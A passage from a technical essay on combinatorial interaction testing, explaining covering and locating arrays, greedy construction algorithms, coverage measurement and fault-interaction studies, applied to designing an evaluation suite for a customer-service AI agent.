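The agent that fails only on Hindi with a related distractor passed all 14 one-at-a-time combinations. It fails in rows 9 and 10 of this array. If it instead succeeds on such conversations 60% of the time, and the evaluator runs one task once per row, there is a 36% chance that both runs pass and the evaluator misses the problem. With only one such row, the chance would be 60%. *Covering arrays of higher index*, which contain every t-way combination at least λ times, reduce this risk. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) recommends them for testing nondeterministic systems.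 With λ = 5, the chance that all five runs pass falls to 8%, but the suite then needs at least 5 × 16 = 80 rows.

The array covers only 497 of the 782 triples across all factors. For language, service type and distractor, it covers 16 of the 48 triples, one per row. One missing triple combines a related distractor, JSON and long tool descriptions, so the suite would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

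### Compared with random rows

An evaluator could also choose 16 combinations at random, picking each level independently and with equal probability. For two factors with a and b levels, the chance that a given pair of levels appears in the 16 rows is 1 − (1 − 1/(ab))¹⁶. That is 64% for a pair of language and service type, and 99% for a pair of tone and document order. Summing these chances over all 169 pairs gives an average of about 142 covered pairs, or 84%. The same calculation works for triples.

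| Method | Rows | Pairs covered (of 169) | Triples covered (of 782) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 14 | 99 (59%) | 230 (29%) |
| Random rows, on average | 16 | 142 (84%) | 389 (50%) |
| Covering array | 16 | 169 (100%) | 497 (64%) |

Random rows cover pairs far better than changing one factor at a time, and they take no planning. They require too many rows only when the evaluator wants every pair. The expected number of missing pairs falls below one only after 54 random rows, and even then some pair may be missing. The gap between random rows and a covering array is wider for triples of ten four-level factors. Kuhn and colleagues report 151 rows with a covering-array program and about 914, six times as many, with random generation.

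### Building an array row by row

Few problems match a known orthogonal array as well as the customer-service suite does, so testers usually rely on search programs. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds a row covering many of the pairs still missing. If each factor has l levels, any given pair of settings appears in 1/l² of all possible rows. An average row therefore covers 1/l² of the missing pairs, and the best row covers at least that many. Adding the best row each time reduces the number of missing pairs by at least this fraction, so the number of rows again grows with the logarithm of the number of factors.

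For the customer-service suite, a program could check all 1,152 combinations each time to find the best one. With dozens of factors this is impossible, so AETG constructs 50 candidate rows and keeps the best. It constructs each candidate as follows:

1. Choose the level that appears in the most missing pairs.
2. Put the other factors in random order.
3. For each factor in turn, choose the level that forms the most missing pairs with the levels already in the row.

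Three of the suite's factors are enough to follow the steps by hand: distractor text, user tone and tool-description length. They have 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 pairs. With one candidate per row, and with ties and random orders settled arbitrarily, the algorithm can produce this array:

| Row | Distractor | Tone | Tool descriptions | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | polite | short | 3 |
| 2 | unrelated | angry | long | 3 |
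| 3 | related | polite | long | 3 |
| 4 | related | angry | short | 3 |
| 5 | none | angry | long | 2 |
| 6 | unrelated | polite | short | 2 |

After two rows, "related" appears in four missing pairs and every other level in at most three, so row 3 starts with a related distractor. Either tone would add one new pair, and the algorithm happens to pick "polite". It then picks long tool descriptions, which add two new pairs. Short ones would add only one, because row 1 already combines them with a polite user.

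Row 4 starts with "angry", which is tied with "short" at three missing pairs. "Short" comes next because it forms a new pair with "angry" and "long" doesn't. A related distractor completes the row because it adds two new pairs, while the other distractor levels add only one each. The last two rows add just two new pairs each, but six rows is the minimum because distractor and tone alone have 3 × 2 = 6 pairs and each row covers only one of them.

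The program makes random choices, so it can produce a different array each time it runs. Cohen and colleagues found that generating 50 arrays and keeping the smallest sometimes reduced the number of rows by 10% to 20%.

### Building an array factor by factor

The algorithm in *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, instead starts with all combinations of levels of the first t factors and then adds one factor at a time. For each new factor, it first gives every existing row the level that covers the most missing combinations, a step called horizontal growth. If any combinations are still missing, the algorithm adds new rows to cover them, which is called vertical growth.

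With the same three factors, the algorithm can begin with tone and tool-description length, which have four combinations. It then adds the distractor:

- Polite, short gets no distractor, since all three levels are tied.
- Polite, long gets an unrelated distractor. "None" would add only one new pair, because it has already occurred with a polite user.
- Angry, short gets a related distractor, which is tied with an unrelated one.
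- Angry, long gets no distractor, which adds two new pairs, while either of the other levels would add one.

Four pairs are now missing: "unrelated" with "angry" and with "short", and "related" with "polite" and with "long". Vertical growth adds a row with an unrelated distractor and an angry user, and leaves the tool descriptions blank. Filling the blank with "short" covers the second missing pair. One more row covers the two pairs with "related", so this array also has six rows. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides on the method, works through the same example with abstract factor names.

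For the customer-service suite, an evaluator would put language and service type first. The algorithm would then start with the 16 unavoidable rows. The array would be as small as possible if vertical growth added no rows, but this isn't guaranteed. In Lei and colleagues' example of strength three, with three two-level factors and one three-level factor, the algorithm starts with eight rows and ends with 14. Twelve are enough if each of two levels of the three-level factor is paired with the four combinations of the other factors in which an even number are at their second level, and the remaining level is paired with the four in which that number is odd.

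### How close the programs come to the minimum

Greedy programs use a large share of their rows to cover the last few pairs. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SeqTG*, ran two widely used ones, Jenny and Microsoft's PICT, on 100 randomly generated systems with 5 to 30 factors. Covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the rows.

Yang and colleagues' own program keeps the first 80% or 90% of the rows from PICT and chooses each further row by integer programming, an exact optimisation method. It then removes any redundant rows. Across 99 industrial benchmarks, keeping 80% of PICT's rows saved an average of 2.9% of the rows, with a median running time of about an hour and a half. Keeping 90% saved 1.5% and took 35 seconds. Such savings matter little to a suite with a few dozen rows. For ten four-level factors, for example, PICT produced 31 rows and the new program 30.

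Greedy programs can do much worse on small, regular problems. For four factors with three levels each, PICT and Jenny produced 13 rows and IPOG produced 12, but an orthogonal array needs only nine. Before running a search program, an evaluator should therefore look for a suitable array in a catalogue, such as Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays*. Another catalogue, *Design of Experiments*, covers arrays with up to 16 rows. It includes an array with four four-level factors and three two-level factors. The evaluator can merge two levels in each of two columns to get the 16-row array for the customer-service suite.

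### Forbidden combinations

Suppose the company doesn't offer banking in Swahili. Row 16 of the array is then impossible, but simply deleting it would lose five allowed pairs: Swahili with no distractor, Swahili with JSON, banking with no distractor, banking with JSON, and no distractor with JSON. The evaluator can restore these pairs by using the free choices to remove the distractor from rows 4 and 13 and switch rows 12 and 13 to JSON. The remaining 15 rows then cover every allowed pair. Fifteen is the minimum because each of the 15 remaining pairs of language and service type needs its own row.

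A forbidden pair can also raise the minimum number of rows. Yang and colleagues tested their program on a 5G radio unit with four settings, each with four levels, where the simplest modulation (the way the signal encodes data) can't occur with the widest bandwidth. The array also had to include one particular triple. The program returned 21 rows, but 17 are enough. In a 16-row orthogonal array, one row contains the forbidden pair. Two rows can replace it, one with the forbidden modulation and another bandwidth, and one with the forbidden bandwidth and another modulation. Both keep the original row's other two settings. The levels can be labeled so that one of the other rows contains the required triple.

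Sixteen rows would not be enough for the radio unit. Each modulation and each bandwidth would have to appear in exactly four rows to be paired with every level of the other two settings. The simplest modulation can be used with only three bandwidths, so one of its pairs would appear twice. The widest bandwidth can be used with only three modulations, so one of its pairs would also appear twice. The 16 rows would therefore cover at most 14 different pairs of modulation and bandwidth, and the array needs 15.

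Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, found that the minimum number of rows can fall and then rise again as more pairs of settings are forbidden. In their example with five two-level factors, the minimum is six rows with zero or one forbidden pair, five with two, and six with three. For two-level factors, covering all pairs with as few rows as possible is easy when no pairs are forbidden, but it becomes NP-hard once some are, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. An evaluator rarely needs the exact minimum, though, and can accept an array with one or two extra rows.

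Finding the pairs that several rules exclude together is more important. If JSON prompts always come with long tool descriptions, and long descriptions always come with the relevant document first, then JSON can never occur with the relevant document last, even though no single rule excludes that pair. A program that doesn't account for such pairs will search for a row that can't exist or report a coverage gap that no row can fill.

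### More strength where it matters, and suites that already exist

Covering all triples takes at least 48 rows, three times as many as covering all pairs. An evaluator who suspects that only certain factors interact can cover triples of those factors and only pairs elsewhere. For language, distractor text and document order, this takes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 rows, and the other four factors can be set so that the same rows cover every remaining pair. In AETG, the tester groups the important factors and gives the group a higher strength. The program covers that group first, then fills in the other factors in each row.

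AETG can also start from complete rows, such as existing tests. If the evaluator has already run the 14 one-at-a-time combinations, nine more rows are enough to cover the 70 missing pairs. These rows combine each of Spanish, Hindi and Swahili with each of airline, telephone and banking, always with an angry user, long tool descriptions and the relevant document last. The distractor is either unrelated or related, and the format is either Markdown or JSON. Each language and each service type appears with both distractors and both formats, and each distractor appears with each format. The total of 23 rows is more than the 16 of a fresh array, but only nine of them are new. Starting from complete rows can also guarantee that the suite includes the most common kinds of conversation, which a covering array might otherwise leave out.

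### Measuring the coverage of an existing suite

An evaluator can calculate the coverage of any suite, however it was built, by labelling each test with its level of every factor and counting the t-way combinations that appear. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, distinguish two measures. Total coverage is the share of allowed t-way combinations that occur in at least one test. Simple coverage is the share of groups of t factors for which every allowed combination occurs. In their example, four tests of four two-level factors cover 19 of the 24 pairs of settings, so total coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs of factors have all their combinations covered, so simple coverage is 33%.

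The one-at-a-time combinations in the customer-service suite have 59% total coverage of pairs and zero simple coverage, because every pair of factors is missing the combinations in which both levels differ from the baseline. A list of the missing combinations is more useful than either number, because the evaluator can see from it which tests to add.

Large suites can have gaps too. Kuhn and colleagues describe a suite of over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables, most of them with two values. Engineers had designed it carefully to cover normal operation and many kinds of fault, but without aiming for combinatorial coverage. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) compares it with other suites that testers built by conventional methods:

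| Suite | Pairs | Triples | 4-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% |
| Data analytics (range of six suites) | 12–65% | 1–39% | not given |

The number of tests alone is therefore a poor guide to coverage. The spacecraft suite missed 6% of pairs despite its thousands of tests, while the lower bound for a covering array of pairs is only 6 × 6 = 36 rows, because the variables with the most values have six each. The spacecraft tests had other purposes, and a few dozen rows couldn't replace them, but a tester could add rows for the missing pairs with little extra work.

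Measuring coverage is only useful if suites with higher coverage find more faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 295,624 test suites for eight open-source software projects. It compared total coverage with alternatives such as the average number of factors in which two tests differ. Total coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detected, although measures of how widely the tests are spread generally took less computation. These results come from conventional software. The same coverage gives weaker assurance for an AI agent that can pass a test by luck.

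If two arrays cover all pairs with the same number of rows, Qin and colleagues' survey of measures suggests preferring the one that covers more triples. One measure, tuple density, adds the share of covered (t + 1)-way combinations to the strength t. For the 16-row array it is 2 + 497/782, or 2.64. An evaluator can try different levels in the free positions and keep the version with the highest density, which takes a little computing time and no extra agent runs.

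## How many factors it takes to cause a software failure

The 16-row array for the customer-service suite covers every pair of settings but misses 285 of the 782 triples. How much this matters depends on how many settings must coincide to cause a failure. The array includes every combination of one or two settings that could cause a failure, but it includes a particular combination of five only by chance. To find out how many settings it takes in ordinary software, researchers at NIST examined records of real failures.

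### Counting conditions in fault reports

For *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo read descriptions of failures and counted the conditions needed to reproduce each one. In their example, a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. That failure needs two conditions, so any suite that covers all pairs of parameter values would find it.

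The first large set of counts comes from *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, by Wallace and Kuhn. They studied medical devices that manufacturers recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. They could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls, but only 109 of the reports had enough detail to count the conditions needed to cause the failure. One device showed an error message instead of an equipment alert when it had old electrodes, which is one condition. Another device's display stopped updating if a pump delivered a bolus (an extra dose given at once) while in body-weight mode, which is two. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump's time setting was unchanged, and the battery was charged. Covering all pairs of conditions would therefore have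 exposed 106 of the 109 failures, or 97%.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo then read 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, did the same for the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The table shows the share of failures caused by at most one, two or three factors. The exact server figures come from Bryce, Lei and colleagues, and the 65% for medical devices comes from Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*.

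| Software | One factor | At most two | At most three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| NASA database | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% |

The browser's failures resembled the server's. More than 70% of the failures in these two programs needed only one or two conditions, and Kuhn and Reilly estimate that covering all 4-way combinations would detect over 95%. No failure needed more than six conditions. Some of the highest counts may be too high, because the researchers included conditions when a report left it unclear whether they were necessary.

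Kuhn's later collection adds several data sets, including two from the database program MySQL, and again no failure involves more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. If no failure needs more than t factors, then covering all t-way combinations is in some sense as good as testing everything. NIST recommends a t of four to six for strong assurance, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

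That advice helps most when software has dozens of settings. The customer-service suite has only seven factors, and a covering array of strength four needs at least 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 rows. An array of strength six needs at least 576 rows, half of all the combinations.

Testing all pairs of input values found between 50% and 97% of failures, depending on the study, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) in *Combinatorial Software Testing*. The share can also vary within one program. When engineers tested the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, all-pairs tests detected over 80% of the bugs in two categories that concerned finding correct plans, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

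### What fault reports leave out

The 97% figure for medical devices is based on only 109 of the 342 recalls. The other 233 reports were too vague to show how many conditions caused the failure, and many gave the cause simply as "software error". A failure that always follows from one setting is easier to report clearly than an intermittent one, so the vague reports may include a larger share of complicated failures. In the worst case, if all 233 failures needed three or more conditions, covering pairs would have exposed only 106 of the 342, or 31%. That is very unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the reports.

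Some failures are never reported. If a failure needs seven independent conditions, and each holds in one use out of ten, it will occur once in ten million uses, and whoever sees it will probably be unable to reproduce it. The absence of seven-factor failures from reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It does suggest that such failures are rare in practice, which may be all a tester needs to know, unless an attacker goes looking for them.

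One experiment avoids the problem of missing reports. NIST had written 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering all combinations of a chosen set of values, so the researchers knew every failure those values could produce. Kuhn compares covering arrays with this complete set:

| Strength | Tests | Failures found (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 27 |
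| 4 | 1,818 | 72 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 72 |
| 6 | 4,227 | 72 |

The array of strength four found all 72 failures with 5% of the tests, as the interaction rule predicts. But the array covering pairs found only 38% of the failures, and the array covering triples found no more. The jump at strength four suggests that many of the failures share a cause, so the percentages could easily be very different in another program.

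Counting conditions also ignores the order of events. A failure may require one event to happen before another, and a table of settings doesn't specify the order unless the tester makes it a factor. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo therefore limit their argument to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have few values. An agent that takes thirty steps, each dependent on the last, doesn't fit the first condition well.

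### Program branches as an explanation

Kuhn offers a possible reason why it takes so few factors to cause a failure. A faulty line can cause a failure only if the inputs lead the program to run it. Which lines run depends on branches, where an "if" or "while" statement tests a condition. If most branches test one or two variables, one or two settings will often be enough to reach the fault.

To check this, Kuhn looked at 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software. The number of variables per condition was distributed similarly to the number of factors per failure in untested software. Kuhn attributes the remaining difference to testing and use removing the easy faults first, which leaves a larger share of hard ones.

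The similarity between the two curves is only suggestive, and Kuhn calls it "one clue". Counting variables branch by branch also ignores nesting. In the pressure and volume example from the first section, each branch tests a single variable, but the faulty line lies inside both branches, so reaching it depends on two variables. The evidence is mixed for the idea that use removes the easy faults. The recalled medical devices were finished products, while the NASA system and the web server were still in development, yet a larger share of the devices' failures needed at most two conditions.

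The branch explanation probably does not apply to a trained network. The network's code has no line that runs only when the user writes in Hindi and the conversation contains a distractor. Many networks contain something like switches, such as units that output zero when a weighted sum of their inputs is negative, but each sum combines many inputs. This structure does not imply that two or three surface factors are enough to cause a failure.

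According to Kuhn, an interaction between factors in software affects the program's path, while in a traditional experiment it typically raises or lowers a measured quantity. An agent's success rate looks more like such a quantity, and small effects on a quantity can add up to a failure that occurs only when many factors combine.

For example, suppose seven settings each make a request slightly harder, all by the same amount: Swahili, banking, a related distractor, JSON, an angry user, long tool descriptions, and the relevant document last. The agent copes with up to five of them but fails with six or more. No row of the 16-row array contains more than five of the seven, so the agent would pass all 16 rows and still fail on 14 of the 1,152 combinations.

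The branch explanation still applies to the customer-service agent's tools, the code that reads its replies and the automatic grader, because these are ordinary programs with branches. If one of them rejects Devanagari digits inside JSON, that is a two-factor failure. Only experiments on models can show whether the model's own failures involve few factors.

### Do random tests find as much?

An evaluator may not need a covering array to find failures, even if most failures need few factors. Several reports of large gains compare covering arrays with tests that people chose by hand, which random tests might also have beaten. In ten projects at six companies, teams with a tool for pairwise testing found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as teams that picked tests in their usual way, and 13% more defects in total. (Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, later founded a company that sells such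 a tool.) Kuhn describes a subway control system in which university students found 22 bugs with 296 combinatorial tests. The company's own 438 tests found seven bugs, including one that the students missed.

*Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006) is the best-known attack on the method. Bach likes combinatorial testing in general but thinks the hype about pairs needs debunking. A suite covers only pairs of the values the tester chose, so if a ventilator fails below 2.2 litres per minute and the suite tries only 5 and 10, it will miss the failure even with full coverage. Foegen (2021) describes another weakness, which testers call masking, where the program may reject an invalid value before the rest of the test has any effect. Planning also takes time, and a tester on the website DevelopSense regrets having planned tests for a product that "desperately needed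 testing right away".

Random tests share most of these weaknesses, since someone has to choose their values too. Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004) challenge covering arrays more directly in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*. They put faults into working programs and found that covering arrays and random suites did not differ significantly in how many faults they detected. The random suites covered nearly the same combinations as the covering arrays.

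Kuhn, Kacker and Lei reply in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator* that this result was to be expected for those programs. In one program, 16 of the 18 factors had only two levels, and in the other, 18 of the 19 had two or three. Each random row has a one in four chance of containing a given pair of settings of two-level factors, so a random suite rarely misses the pair. A random suite as large as the covering array covers 94% of pairs for ten two-level factors and 82% for ten factors with ten levels each.

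Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also ran their own comparison, on a program that simulates a computer network. Some of its 31 million combinations of settings cause a deadlock, in which parts of the network wait for each other indefinitely. They ran one covering array of each strength at five traffic levels, and eight random suites of the same size at each level. These are the average numbers of deadlocks per suite:

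| Strength | Tests | Covering array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 161 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 11.7 |

In the significance tests, random testing did better than the pairwise array, there was no clear difference at strength three, and the covering array did better at strength four. These conclusions look too strong. The significance tests treat the five traffic levels as separate evidence, but every level used the same array at a given strength, and the strength-four array produced exactly 14 deadlocks each time. About 2% of random tests caused a deadlock, so more than half of random 28-test suites would find none, as the pairwise array did. Among random suites of 752 tests, the number of deadlocks would have a standard deviation of about 3, so 14 is not unusual either. With only one array per strength, the experiment can't really show which method is better.

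They explain the result at strength two by saying that the random tests covered more 4-way and 5-way combinations. The percentages they give can't be right, however. They report that 28 random tests covered half of all 4-way combinations, but the simulator's 14 settings have 157,948 of these and each test contains 1,001, so 28 tests can cover at most 18%. The random tests may still have covered more, because a program that fills an array's free positions with the same value each time misses chances to cover larger combinations. The published version, *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, suggests filling those positions at random.

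The choice between covering arrays and random testing should matter most when failures are rare, because almost any suite will run into a common one. The number of factors and the constraints between them also matter. Arcuri and Briand (2012) prove in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* that, without constraints, random testing approaches the effectiveness of covering arrays as the number of factors grows. A random row's chance of containing a particular pair of values doesn't depend on how many other factors there are, but a covering array needs more rows as factors are added, so a random suite of the same size has more chances to include the pair. With hundreds or thousands of factors, computing the array can also take so long that random testing becomes the better choice.

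Arcuri and Briand show that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than a covering array when constraints rule out some combinations of settings. Suppose a program has a feature that users can turn on only when ten other on-off settings are all off. There are 1,024 valid combinations without the feature and one with it, so a tester who draws valid combinations at random will hardly ever test the feature. Any covering array has to include the one combination that turns it on.

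A covering array suits the customer-service suite because the suite has few factors, several of them have three or four levels, and each run costs money. The array's advantage over random combinations shrinks when the agent's results vary from run to run. If the agent always fails on Swahili with banking, a pair that appears in only one of the array's 16 rows, the array is certain to reveal the failure, while 16 random combinations have a 64% chance. If the agent fails on that pair in 40% of runs, and the evaluator runs one task per row, the chances are 40% for the array and 33% for random combinations. The array is still the better choice, since it needs no extra runs.

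## Finding the combination behind a failure

A failed row of the customer-service array contains 21 pairs of settings, and any pair that doesn't also appear in a passing row may have caused the failure. To find the cause among the remaining pairs, the evaluator can either design the array so that the pattern of failures identifies it, or make a few extra runs after seeing which rows failed.

### Crossing out what passed

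Crossing out every pair that appears in a passing row is safe if a row gives the same result every time. Assume this for now, and suppose the agent always fails on Hindi with a related distractor, so that rows 9 and 10 of the 16-row array fail and the others pass. Row 9 combines Hindi, retail, a related distractor, JSON, an angry user, short tool descriptions and the relevant document last. Row 11 clears Hindi with an angry user, row 13 clears retail with a related distractor, and the other passing rows clear 14 more pairs. Five suspects remain in row 9:

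- Hindi with retail
- Hindi with a related distractor
- Hindi with JSON
- Hindi with the relevant document last
- retail with JSON

In row 10, the suspect pairs are Hindi with airline, Hindi with a related distractor, and Hindi with the relevant document last. If only one pair is faulty, it must appear in both failing rows, so it is either Hindi with a related distractor or Hindi with the relevant document last. The array can't distinguish these two pairs because no row contains one without the other.

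A single failing row can leave more possible causes. If the agent always fails on Swahili with banking, only row 16 fails. That row also has no distractor and a JSON prompt, and none of the six pairs among these four settings appears in any other row, so any of the six could explain the failure.

Larger systems can leave far more suspect combinations. In *BayesFLo*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) tested an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 factors and a known fault that occurred only when three particular settings were combined. Two of the 19 runs failed, leaving 149 suspects of two or three settings each. To rank them, Ji and colleagues give each setting a small prior probability of causing failures and multiply the probabilities of the settings in a combination, so larger combinations start out less likely. They then update the probabilities using the test results. The true cause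 ranked first, at 55%, while two older methods would have had an engineer check all eight suspect pairs before any triple. But the true cause was the only suspect that appeared in both failing runs, so an engineer who assumed a single cause could have found it without calculating probabilities.

Their other example, a test of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, had 15 factors and a faulty pair they chose themselves. Six of 23 runs failed, leaving 54 suspect pairs. Two of these appeared in all six failures, and the method gave each a probability of 50%. The true pair rose to 67% only after Ji and colleagues doubled the prior probabilities for five newly added factors, one of which was part of the fault. Such prior knowledge is useful when it is right. A company that has just rewritten its tool descriptions, for example, has good reason to suspect them first.

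### Giving every cause its own pattern of failures

ρ(T) is the set of rows that contain the t-way combination T. For a set of combinations, ρ is the set of rows that contain at least one of them, which are exactly the rows that fail if those combinations are the faulty ones. An array is (d, t)-locating if any two different sets of at most d t-way combinations have different ρ. If at most d combinations are faulty, only one set of that size or smaller can then explain the failures.

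In a detecting array, for any set of at most d faulty combinations and any other combination T, at least one row contains T and none of the faulty ones. That row passes, which shows that T is not faulty.

Aldaco, Colbourn and Syrotiuk, in *Locating Arrays*, illustrate the difference between covering and locating with five two-level factors. Their six rows cover all 40 pairs of settings. In the table, each digit is the level of one factor, in order from factor 1 to factor 5:

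| Row | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01111 | fail |
| 2 | 10100 | pass |
| 3 | 01000 | fail |
| 4 | 10011 | pass |
| 5 | 00001 | pass |
| 6 | 11010 | pass |

Each setting appears in at least one passing row, so no setting causes failures on its own. Crossing out the pairs that appear in passing rows leaves nine possible causes. Only one of them, factor 1 at 0 with factor 2 at 1, appears in both row 1 and row 3, which failed, so if a single pair is at fault, it is this one.

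If only row 1 fails, the cause could be any of the six pairs that appear in no other row, such as factor 1 at 0 with factor 3 at 1. The array is therefore not (1, 2)-locating. It is (1, 1)-locating, because each of the ten single settings appears in a different set of rows, but it can't identify two faulty settings. If rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 fail, the causes could be factor 1 at 0 and either factor 4 at 0 or factor 3 at 1.

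The locating property requires extra rows. *Scalable level-wise screening experiments using locating arrays* (Akhtar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two two-level and two three-level factors, where the covering array has nine rows and the locating array has 13.

The customer-service suite needs at least 22 rows to locate one faulty pair, because two pairs that each appear only once, in the same row, can't be told apart. With 21 rows, at least 11 of the 16 pairs of language and service type would appear only once. So would at least three of the 12 pairs in each of four other combinations: language and distractor, language and format, service type and distractor, and service type and format. At least 23 pairs would therefore appear only once, and with only 21 rows, at least two of them would share a row.

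An array that covers all triples can always locate a single faulty pair, because for every other pair it has a row that contains that pair with one of the faulty pair's settings changed. But covering all triples takes at least 48 rows for the customer-service suite.

Locating several faults at once is much harder to plan for. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, count the comparisons needed to check an array for 20 three-level factors. There are 1,710 pairs of settings, so checking that each has its own set of rows takes about 1.5 million comparisons. Allowing for two faulty pairs at once raises this to over a trillion. Their program avoids most of this work by building a covering array, sorting the possible causes by the rows they appear in, and then adding rows to separate any causes that appear in exactly the same ones.

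### Seventy-five factors in a wireless network

Aldaco, Colbourn and Syrotiuk also used a locating array to find which settings affect the speed of file transfers in a simulated network of mobile devices that relay each other's data without fixed equipment. The simulation has 75 factors with two to ten levels each, which makes more than 10⁴³ combinations. The researchers ran 421 of them, ten times each.

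One array was built by stacking three copies of a 143-row covering array with the levels shuffled, then adding three rows and removing 11. For any two pairs of settings, at least two of its rows contain one pair without the other.

Speed is a quantity, not a pass or a fail, so crossing out doesn't work. Aldaco and colleagues instead built a statistical model one term at a time, using the logarithm of the average speed in each row:

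1. Predict the overall average for every row, and calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and predicted values.
2. For every single setting and every pair of settings, compare the residuals in the rows that contain it with those in the other rows.
3. Add the setting or pair with the clearest difference to the model, and recalculate the size of every effect in the model.
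4. Calculate new residuals and repeat until another term barely improves the fit.

A larger difference can be weaker evidence if it comes from fewer rows. In a small example with eight rows, the average speed is 131,255 bits per second higher with one data flow than with 18. The difference is larger, about 183,000, for one flow combined with a particular distribution of errors. But that pair appears in only two rows, and one of them has by far the highest speed in the experiment. In the 421-row array, some settings appear about 200 times and some pairs only a handful of times. Aldaco and colleagues therefore grouped the terms by how often they appear, picked the best in each group with a rank test, and compared only those.

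After 12 rounds, the model explained 84% of the variation between rows. It contained eight single settings and four pairs, involving nine of the 75 factors. The strongest terms concerned how the simulator introduces transmission errors. Small data packets reduced speed, and giving the devices a smaller area to move in increased it.

As a check, Aldaco and colleagues ran all 512 combinations of the nine factors at two levels each, with the other 66 factors at their defaults. The four strongest terms were the same as before. This confirms that the nine factors matter, but it can't show whether the screening missed any of the other 66. A model based on the 512 combinations was less accurate on 100 random combinations of all 75 factors, predicting an average speed a third below the simulated one.

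### Why identifying takes fewer rows than measuring

Estimating effects separately takes at least one row per effect. With only two levels each, 75 factors have 75 main effects and 2,775 two-factor interactions, so estimating all of these and the overall average takes at least 2,851 rows. This minimum grows with the square of the number of factors.

To identify one faulty pair, the evaluator only needs each possible pair to produce a different pattern of passes and failures across the rows. The same 75 factors have 11,100 pairs of settings, and 14 rows can produce 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, enough for each pair to have its own. A real locating array needs more rows, because the evaluator can't choose each pair's pattern freely. But the required number still grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, as it does for covering arrays.

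The reduction in rows depends on the assumption that few effects matter. If dozens of settings each lower the score a little, no small array can separate their effects. The reduction is also smaller when there are few factors. For the customer-service suite, estimating the average, all main effects and all two-factor interactions means estimating 84 numbers, which takes at least 84 rows, while a locating array needs at least 22.

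### When the agent passes by luck

Crossing out combinations becomes unreliable when results vary from run to run. Suppose the agent succeeds on Hindi with a related distractor 60% of the time, as in the two-by-two table, and the evaluator runs each row once. Rows 9 and 10, which both contain this pair, both fail only 16% of the time. In the other 84%, at least one of them passes and the evaluator crosses out the real cause. If row 9 fails and row 10 passes, the remaining candidates are Hindi with retail, Hindi with JSON, and retail with JSON, none of which causes the failure.

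Rows without the faulty combination can also fail. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of the other 14 rows, the chance that at least one of them fails is 77%. The evaluator then has to explain a failure that has no particular cause. The chance of getting the correct pattern, in which only rows 9 and 10 fail, is below 4%.

One remedy is an array in which more rows distinguish each possible cause from every other. Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2019), in *Robustness of Recovery in Locating Array-Based Screening Experiments*, call the minimum number of such rows the separation, δ. An ordinary locating array guarantees a separation of only one, so a single bad result can make two causes look alike. According to Seidel and colleagues, an array with separation δ still works when up to δ − 1 results are missing or are outliers, provided the evaluator knows which results to ignore. But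 an evaluator can't tell a lucky pass from any other pass. When the wrong results can't be identified, the array is guaranteed to give the right answer only if there are fewer than δ/2 of them. The same limit applies to error-correcting codes, which *Detecting arrays for effects of single factors* uses to construct arrays with high separation.

Seidel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data from a model with ten three-level factors, five of which had an effect. They added random noise, measured as a percentage of the range of the results, and counted how many of the five factors their method ranked in its top five:

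| Noise | Separation 1 (28 rows) | Separation 3 (58 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 5 | 5 |
| 40% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | not reported | 5 |
| 60% | not reported | 4 |
| 70% | not reported | 3 |

The array with higher separation did better, but it has twice as many rows, so a fairer comparison would run the 28-row array twice. The 28-row array also did better at 30% noise than at 20%, which suggests that chance affected the results.

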